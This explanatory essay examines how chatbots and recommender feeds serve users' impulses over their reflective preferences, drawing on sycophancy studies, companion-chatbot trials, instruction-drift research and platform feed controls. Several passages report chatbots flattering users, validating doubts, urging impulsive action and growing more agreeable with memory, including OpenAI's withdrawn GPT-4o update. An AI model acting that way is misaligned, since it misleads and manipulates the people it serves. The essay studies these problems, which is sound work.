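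Participants often described the flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The listener at her desk knows that the singer distracts her but struggles to act on that knowledge. Someone who mistakes flattery for an impartial opinion has a different problem, because she approves of it even on reflection.

### Ratings before and after regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), working mainly at the AI company Anthropic, looked for similar problems in real use. *Who's in Charge?* used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could "disempower" users by giving them false beliefs, or by leading them to make value judgements that weren't really their own or to act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, arose in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

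In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average in conversations with signs that the user had already acted against her values. The researchers describe about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to others, such as partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

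This is the most direct evidence that users approve of replies they may later regret, but the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they didn't follow the same people from approval to regret. The low ratings are also partly a result of how the researchers identified these cases, because the signs they looked for often included expressions of regret. And people choose whether to rate a conversation, so the ratings may not represent users in general.

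Asking people again later wouldn't catch every problem. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs got above-average ratings, and most of those users expressed continued belief rather than regret.

The researchers then tested whether Anthropic's training would encourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke such replies and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They selected the answers scored highest by a preference model, which predicts how good people would find a reply. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting from more answers didn't change the share of disempowering replies much, so the model neither amplified nor corrected the bias in users' ratings.

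### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

Approval can also fade while attachment grows. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions of the chatbot, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship.

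In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But participants with the warm versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were more interested in having an AI companion in the future. The effects were strongest for moderately warm versions, because the warmest one put people off.

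Participants didn't rate the warm versions as more helpful, and after a month those versions had made no measurable difference to their emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single conversations, which companies typically use for training, overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run.

They also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen, and found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure alone means little, since about a quarter of people would fall into this group if both trends were random. Comparing versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person showed this pattern.

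Sadness grew mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Because the researchers set the schedule, the trial can't show whether people would have used the chatbot more than they wanted to. It does suggest that a month of use can change what people want, a possibility Shirali's model excludes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that preferences often form through interaction, including when people are asked about them. If so, even a survey after a month wouldn't simply reveal what users had wanted all along.

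Memory had little effect in this trial. Participants noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but they didn't find it more appealing or feel better after a month. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a five-day trial at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships. How close they felt to it and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Turning off memory may therefore do little to prevent attachment.

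People who choose an AI companion may respond more strongly than participants in a trial. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) used diaries and interviews to follow 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. Participants reported better wellbeing and new social skills, but also said the relationship felt like a drug they couldn't quit. The study is small and has no comparison group, so it can't show what the companions caused, but it does show that someone can look back on their use and find it both good for them and hard to control.

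### An update that testers liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct and safe and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

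Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

This early account comes from OpenAI itself and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. Still, the company treated users' approval as a reason to release a model that it withdrew within days. A user who wanted candid replies could have rated every flattering one badly without preventing the update, and the withdrawal changed everyone's replies at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that no single default can suit all of ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million a week at the time.

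### Do instructions last?

Users who dislike the default can write their own instructions, but chatbots don't always follow them. In *Offscript*, Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025) tested 65 custom instructions shared on Reddit. For each one, an AI auditor held conversations with GPT-5 Chat and flagged replies that seemed to break the instruction. It flagged at least one reply for about 85% of the instructions. However, two human reviewers agreed on a violation in only 22% of the flagged conversations, and the auditor had provoked some of the failures by asking for the opposite of the instruction.

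In those provoked failures, the model consistently gave priority to the latest message. When a standing instruction asked for brief answers and the auditor then asked for three paragraphs, the model wrote three paragraphs. This is convenient for a user who has changed her mind, but it also means that she can't bind herself with an instruction written on reflection. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food, would still get fast food from such a model if she asked for it.

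Chatbots can also follow instructions less closely over time without any conflicting request. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which chatbots drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the model's attention to the original instruction weakens as the conversation grows. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), models followed users' preferences less well as their input grew from about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, or word fragments.

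How much an instruction's effect fades depends on the steering method. *Model vs. User* (2026) compared four ways of steering a small model towards different values over ten rounds. In one test, the effect of one method had reversed by the seventh round, while another method worked throughout.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) reports evidence in the other direction. Models followed a user's first preference better when the user added others, even unrelated ones. Adding a conflicting preference helped more than adding a compatible one, though in those tests the model had to follow the later preference.

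It also helps when users say explicitly that their preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models keep up with a simulated user's changing preferences. Stating a change outright instead of implying it raised accuracy by 22 percentage points for one model and 11 for another, but only to 49% and 69%.

Occasional lapses are a minor nuisance for the engineer. If he had to repeat his request every eight replies, and each repeat took 0.1 off his total, he would still average almost 0.99 per reply, compared with 0.8 if he never asked. He can also easily see when an answer is too long, whereas a user who has asked for honest criticism may not notice when the chatbot starts agreeing with her again.

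A chatbot's memory of its user can make this worse. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people, who mostly asked questions they would have asked a chatbot anyway. They then had five models give advice on personal conflicts, with and without information from those chats. A memory profile of the user increased agreement with the user by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

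What a chatbot remembers about a user sometimes makes it too agreeable. *PersistBench* (2026) describes models that deferred to a user's mistaken opinions because their memory recorded her as an expert. But Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro also became more agreeable after long artificial conversations that contained nothing about the user, so deleting memories wouldn't always help.

### Is a sentence enough?

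OpenAI tells users that they can teach ChatGPT their preferences and that it will follow their guidance. This suggests that steering takes little effort because users can do it in plain language. That seems right for the engineer, who knows what he wants and can easily check whether he got it.

The experiments on flattery suggest that plain-language instructions can change more than the length of a chatbot's replies. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng and colleagues explain that both chatbots in the live chat were versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Written instructions were therefore enough to make a model that often sided with users by default criticize them instead. A user who wants honest advice needs a subtler instruction than one to disapprove automatically, though. She might also not keep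 the setting for long, since participants rated the critical chatbot lower and were less willing to use it again.

The opposing view is that no single user can fix the problem, because it comes from training on approval. The GPT-4o episode supports this for default behavior, which matters a great deal if few people change the defaults. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many users set custom instructions. The closest evidence is that users directly request only about one in twenty memory updates.

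But training on approval doesn't have to make a chatbot flattering. Companies also train on other signals, and the preference model that Anthropic tested didn't favour disempowering replies overall. The differences between models in the memory experiment also suggest that companies have some control over sycophancy. A user can't choose how companies train their models, but she can often override the resulting behaviour in her own conversations.

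A user's written request is a clearer signal than a long conversation, but it may come from impulse rather than system 2. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) reviews research in which people told ChatGPT to express very strong emotions, such as love, or customised companions to mirror their own traits.

The therapy client first has to suspect that conversations he enjoys and trusts aren't helping him. If he then asks for more challenge, he has to leave that instruction in place when the replies become less pleasant, even though he could cancel it with his next message. These are bigger obstacles for him than a long critical horizon, since the instruction could improve the very next reply.

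## Remedies: changing the controls, the objective or the intermediary

Social media companies now accept some of the written requests that chatbot users have made for years. Such controls make steering easier. Changing what the algorithm maximises could make steering unnecessary, and software acting for the user could steer for her. Evidence from real users supports few of these remedies, and only simulations support the most ambitious ones.

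### Telling the feed in words

Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" in the United States in December 2025. It shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics behind their recommendations and lets them type in what they want more or less of. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, updated since), the tool began with short videos and has covered the whole app, worldwide in English, since June 2026.

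On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can ask for what they want to see in a public post that begins "Dear Algo", as Meta (2026) explains in *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*. A private version followed in June, according to Сизов (2026) in *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж*. In October, Facebook introduced a chatbot prompt for adding and removing interests, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*.

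YouTube is testing a custom feed in the United States that follows a written prompt, such as one asking for short guided meditations after work. TikTok (2025) offers settings for broad topics and an AI-powered filter for unwanted keywords.

| Service | What users can ask for | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | More or less of any topic they type in | English only |
| Threads | More or less of a topic | Public requests last three days; private ones last one, three or seven |
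| Facebook | Interests to add or remove | Covers the feed and short videos |
| YouTube | A separate feed that matches a prompt | One at a time; expires after 30 days without use |
| TikTok topic settings | More or less of certain broad topics | Can't remove a topic entirely |
| TikTok keyword filters | No videos that match certain words or similar ones | 100 words in mid-2025 |

If the listener's music player had a control like this and it worked at once, she would be in the same position as the engineer with his chatbot. Asking would be worthwhile even if she considered only the next interaction, whereas refusing the singer was worthwhile only if she looked five interactions ahead.

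Expiry dates bring back some of the difficulty. A Threads user who always picks the longest option has to renew her request 52 times a year. Each renewal takes little effort, but it is another chance to decide not to bother that day. Temporary requests work better for someone who wants more basketball during the playoffs than for someone who wants to stay away from gambling for good. The gambler might also have been reluctant to make the request in a public post, which was the only option until June.

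YouTube's custom feed comes closer to what the listener needs, because it lets a user say what she wants on a particular occasion without giving up her ordinary feed. But she can still return to the ordinary feed with one tap, and what she watches in the custom feed is added to her watch history and may influence her main recommendations. According to PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt*, the feature works only if watch history and search history are both on, so it excludes people who turned them off to keep their lapses from affecting their recommendations.

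Separate accounts for work and leisure avoid this mixing, although the listener still has to refuse the singer at work. A private mode keeps a lapse from affecting later recommendations, but it also keeps the algorithm from learning from the listener's refusals. Resetting a feed, which TikTok's *Control your scroll* also lists as an option, erases the effects of both old lapses and old refusals. The algorithm then has to rely on what most people like, which in the listener's case may be the singer.

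Meta doesn't say in its announcements how many people use the new tools or how much their feeds change. One of the few public figures comes from The Jerusalem Post, which reported in 2025 that TikTok users had filtered more than 200 million keywords. That total could have come from as few as about two million of TikTok's more than one billion users, if each had used all 100 available filters.

Social Media Today predicted that most people wouldn't use Instagram's control, and thought this would reassure Meta, because AI-recommended videos were driving its growth in engagement. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) describes such tools as a way for platforms to increase engagement. Both could be right, since a user who asks for more of something she enjoys will probably stay longer, but the listener's request would reduce the time spent listening on the platform.

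### How much a request counts

A platform that accepts written requests has to weigh them against everything else its algorithm takes into account. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows how it could do this. An ordinary recommender scores each item by how likely the user is to click on it, like it and so on. CTRL-Rec adds to that score a weighted estimate of how well the item fits the user's request.

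The researchers had a language model judge how well films matched many simulated requests, then trained a smaller, faster system to imitate its judgements. The smaller system matters because a platform can't run a large language model on billions of items for every request. It also lets the request influence which items the recommender considers, instead of only reordering a short list.

Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, tried the system. Each spent eight minutes looking for films using genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using the same filters plus written requests.

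| Measure | Filters only | With written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Sense of control (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort (out of 7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" were not statistically significant, while the others were. So writing requests made steering easier without making it noticeably more work. But the participants were film enthusiasts choosing films they might watch some day, with nothing to tempt them away, and the study didn't check whether they later watched the films.

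It also gave requests almost all the weight (0.995 on a scale where 1 would ignore past ratings). A commercial platform might give them less. Suppose the music player scores content by the number of songs it leads to, which is 10 for the singer and 5 for calm music, and adds w points to anything that matches the listener's request. If she asks for calm music, she gets it only if w is more than 5. If the singer kept her listening for 50 songs, w would have to be more than 45. Her request is therefore most likely to fail against the content she finds hardest to resist, unless the platform sets w with such cases in mind. Platforms usually choose weights by experiment, and if they judge those experiments by engagement, they have a reason to keep w low. The paper suggests that users could set the weight themselves.

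The paper also suggests that users could make conditional requests, such as one for no political content after 8pm. Users can't express such conditions through skips or "Not Interested" buttons. To follow the 8pm request, the system would need to know the time. The researchers didn't test conditional requests on real users.

### Learning value from return visits

Users wouldn't need to ask for anything if the platform could work out what was good for them. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a platform can't learn this from session lengths. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) look instead at when people come back. They assume that a session which appealed only to system 1 may bring the user back soon, but that this effect fades faster than the effect of a valuable session.

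Their model is a Hawkes process, a type of model also used for earthquakes, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. The rate at which a user opens the app at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)],

where the sum runs over her earlier visits and s is the time since each one. The base rate μ covers visits that have nothing to do with earlier sessions. For each session, α₁ and α₂ are the numbers of extra visits it is expected to trigger directly through system 1 and system 2. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ determine how fast these effects fade, and β₁ is larger.

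Suppose that time is in days and that β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, as in the paper's simulations. Two sessions can then trigger the same number of visits at different times:

| Session | Extra visits within a day | Extra visits later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly moreish (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Mostly valuable (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

A platform could use the timing of a user's visits, though not their number alone, to work out which kinds of content have lasting value for that user. It could then rank items only by that value.

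Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects under certain conditions. The effects must fade at different rates, the platform must already have a good description of each item, and the user must have seen a sufficient variety of content. What she sees also can't depend on the timing of her earlier return visits. That last condition is hard for an adaptive algorithm to meet, because it changes what it shows as it learns from each visit.

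In simulations, the method found the most valuable items, while ranking by engagement lost almost half the attainable value even when what appealed to system 1 conflicted only slightly with what system 2 valued. However, the researchers generated the data from their own model, so the results don't establish whether real people behave this way. One experiment also used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, which someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce. The paper suggests pooling data from similar users, which would help if their inner conflicts were similar too.

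The biggest doubt is whether people come back because they benefited. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that value and long-term retention go together, but they leave out long-term addiction, where someone keeps returning whatever her sessions were like. Yet social media can be habit-forming, and the warm chatbots in the British trial made people want an AI companion more without measurably helping them. A platform that took such return visits as evidence of value could reward the habit. The problem is different for the listener, who opens her player every working morning because she needs music. The timing of her visits may therefore be weak evidence of the value of what it played the day before.

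### Recommending what a user will actually choose

Even a platform that knew what was best for its users would have trouble getting them to choose it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) report in *Recommendation and Temptation* that one of them ordered "Lawrence of Arabia" as a first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher eventually saw the film on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

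In the model, each item has an enrichment u, which is what the user gets out of it, and a temptation v, which is its immediate appeal. The user chooses the item with the highest score λu + (1 − λ)v, where λ is the weight she gives to enrichment. She can also choose an outside option, such as studying or gambling, that the platform doesn't control.

Invented numbers can illustrate the paper's examples. If λ is 0.25, online gambling, with an enrichment of −4 and a temptation of 6, scores 3.5. Studying for an exam, with an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1, scores 3.25.

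| The platform recommends | u | v | Score | If she might gamble instead | If she might study instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A talk on language models | 8 | 0 | 2 | Gambles (−4) | Studies (10) |
| "MythBusters", a popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 | Watches the show (5) | Watches the show (5) |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7 | Watches cats (1) | Watches cats (1) |

The best recommendation for the gambler is "MythBusters", which is tempting enough to keep her from gambling and does her some good. The best one for the student is the talk, because she will ignore it and go back to her books. Offering all three would be no better than offering only the cats, since both would choose the cats.

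Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment, given the user's likely choice. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option the user has at the moment.

The platform would compare choices with ratings to estimate enrichment and temptation. The model assumes that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose one. Suppose λ is 0.75 for ratings and 0.25 for choices. An item that scores 2 by choice and 6 by rating must have an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 0, like the talk. If people rated items as impulsively as they chose them, the two scores would be the same and the platform couldn't separate enrichment from temptation. That may well happen with chatbots, since people gave higher ratings to replies that flattered them.

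In a simulation of 1,000 users choosing among 250 items, the researchers' method produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, by ratings, by temptation or by enrichment alone, even when it had to estimate the values from past data. When the outside options were tempting and bad for users, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by enrichment alone because it kept users away from something worse.

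They also used real film ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. But the data didn't show which films users had turned down, so the researchers simulated the choices. No real user has received recommendations from the method. A platform would also have reasons not to try it, since it would have to ask people what they do elsewhere, and the feed that is best for the student makes her leave.

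Breaks are a milder way of letting people go. Users normally have to set up reminders themselves, but in *Learning to Take a Break*, Saig and Rosenfeld propose that the platform learn when each person needs a break. Their aim is still long-term engagement, so the system would suggest breaks to prevent burnout, not necessarily when system 2 would choose to stop.

### Asking people what they think

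Meta uses viewers' survey answers to help train the ranking of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. This requires little effort from most users, because the algorithm can use what it learns from respondents when ranking videos for everyone else. But how well it works depends on the question. If a survey asked the listener whether the singer matched her interests, she could truthfully say yes even while the singer was ruining her morning's work. It would be better to ask whether she was glad to have heard the singer at that time.

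Anwar and colleagues describe a study of Twitter in which political tweets chosen by users' stated preferences left them more satisfied, and with fewer negative emotions, than those chosen by the engagement-based algorithm. This is some evidence for using stated preferences to rank political posts, but it doesn't show that people would spend less time on things they regret.

Forethought, a research organisation, has sketched a recommender that would aim for what users still endorse days or weeks later. According to Griffith in *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, it would combine later ratings, interviews with users and models of their preferences from several sources. Waiting gives users time to feel regret, but it wouldn't identify the chatbot users who went on believing something false.

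Griffith thinks that such a system is technically feasible and that money is the obstacle. He once built recommendations for a job site, where employers, applicants and the site all wanted good matches. A dating app that charges a subscription has the opposite incentive, because it loses customers when they find a partner. Even the job site's good incentives were fragile. The recommendations became so popular that they drew people away from the search page, which carried the advertising, and the company lost thousands of dollars a day.

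### Software on the user's side

A user could also put her own software between herself and the platform. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers have built tools that use a language model to reorder people's social media feeds by values they choose, such as "cheerful" or "knowledge". Such tools usually work with a small set of posts that the platform has already selected, so reordering won't help if the platform has selected nothing but the singer.

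Mozilla's browser extension is the largest test described so far of software that responds on its users' behalf, and it had limited success. Users still had to point out each video they wanted to reject, but an AI agent could do that for them. The agent might even press "Not Interested" overnight, so the user wouldn't have to give up anything.

An agent would also provide the advance commitment that Shirali's model assumes. A person can't easily bind herself to a habit, but software can refuse the singer every weekday morning. This would deal with slips as well.

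The difficulty comes when the listener overrides the agent. Suppose the agent starts by putting the chance that she has changed her mind about her instruction at 10%. People who have changed their minds override such a rule nine times in ten, and people who haven't do so three times in ten. After three overrides in a row, an agent that learns by Bayes' rule will raise that chance to 75%. This is much the same mistake as the music player made at the start, although no advertising money is involved.

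An agent that ignored every override would be no better, since people change their minds. The agent could instead let her hear the song but leave the rule in place until the evening, and then ask her about it. Or it could delay any change to the rule until the next day. Both solutions favour her reflective self. It seems best for the listener to decide whether she wants that when she sets up the agent, so that neither the platform nor the agent has to guess which of her selves to obey.

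Platforms may not allow these remedies. Griffith expects platforms to respond to filtering add-ons with legal threats and changes to their own code, because a feed that is better for users may be worse for advertisers. An agent from a company that also sold advertising would have the same conflict of interest.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. One common version, a feed of recent posts from accounts the user follows, is one of the options in Meta's *User Control*.

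In a feed without profiling, the user's lapses no longer shape later recommendations. She doesn't have to steer the feed, but she also can't steer it by her behaviour. On a social network she can still choose whom to follow, but a music player without profiling might play whatever is popular, and that could be the singer. People spent less time on Facebook and Instagram when they were given chronological feeds, which may be why platforms don't make them the default.

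The law can also target the features that keep people on an app. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised feed. Removing autoplay would help people who have never heard of a feed control, including those who don't realise they overuse the app. It would also mildly inconvenience people who are happy to let the next video play.

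### Would more control be enough?

One objection to relying on controls is that most people leave the settings alone. Giving explicit feedback takes effort, and Li and colleagues cite research in which the few users who gave it tended to be more expressive. A platform that learned from their requests might therefore serve people like them better than everyone else.

Platforms are partly responsible for how little people use these controls. Mozilla's participants gave more feedback when the button was easier to reach, and a control that appears when someone opens the app will probably get more use than one behind an icon. But a person who sees no reason to change her feed, like the therapy client who mistakes validation for good therapy, won't use even a well-designed control.

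Part of the objection applies even to people who use every setting. They can choose only from what the platform offers, and they depend on its data about other people. No listener could describe her taste in music fully enough for a player to choose her morning songs without data on what similar listeners enjoyed. The settings give her real control, but over only a small part of what determines her feed.

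Competition could widen users' choice of feeds. If several companies could each offer their own ranking of the same posts, a user unhappy with one could switch to another, and perhaps pay for a feed that didn't depend on advertising. This would require the platforms to share their data. Users would also have to be able to tell which feed was better for them, which is hard when the harm is slow to appear. Independent audits might help, as long as users could tell which auditors to trust.

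A working control would solve most of the problem for the listener, who knows what she wants and when. People who don't know they have a problem need better defaults, which someone else has to choose.

### Who decides what users really want?

That raises the worry that platforms would use talk of "true interests" to impose their own ideas of what is good for people. For example, a company could hide political posts it disliked and say that users would later be glad it did. The dispute over whether anyone has a single set of true preferences makes such claims hard to check.

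Anwar and colleagues reply that their recommender only helps people get what they already want and has no moral goals of its own. They argue that ranking by engagement isn't neutral, because every recommender has to serve one self or the other. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks platforms could avoid the choice by ranking by clicks. But the argument doesn't show that a platform can identify the reflective self correctly, or that it would use that power honestly if it could.

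They also suggest letting users choose at the start between the proposed system and one based on engagement, and predict that users would always choose the proposed system. The listener probably would if asked at nine in the morning, before the music started, but she might choose the engagement-based system if asked at twenty to ten, while the singer was playing.
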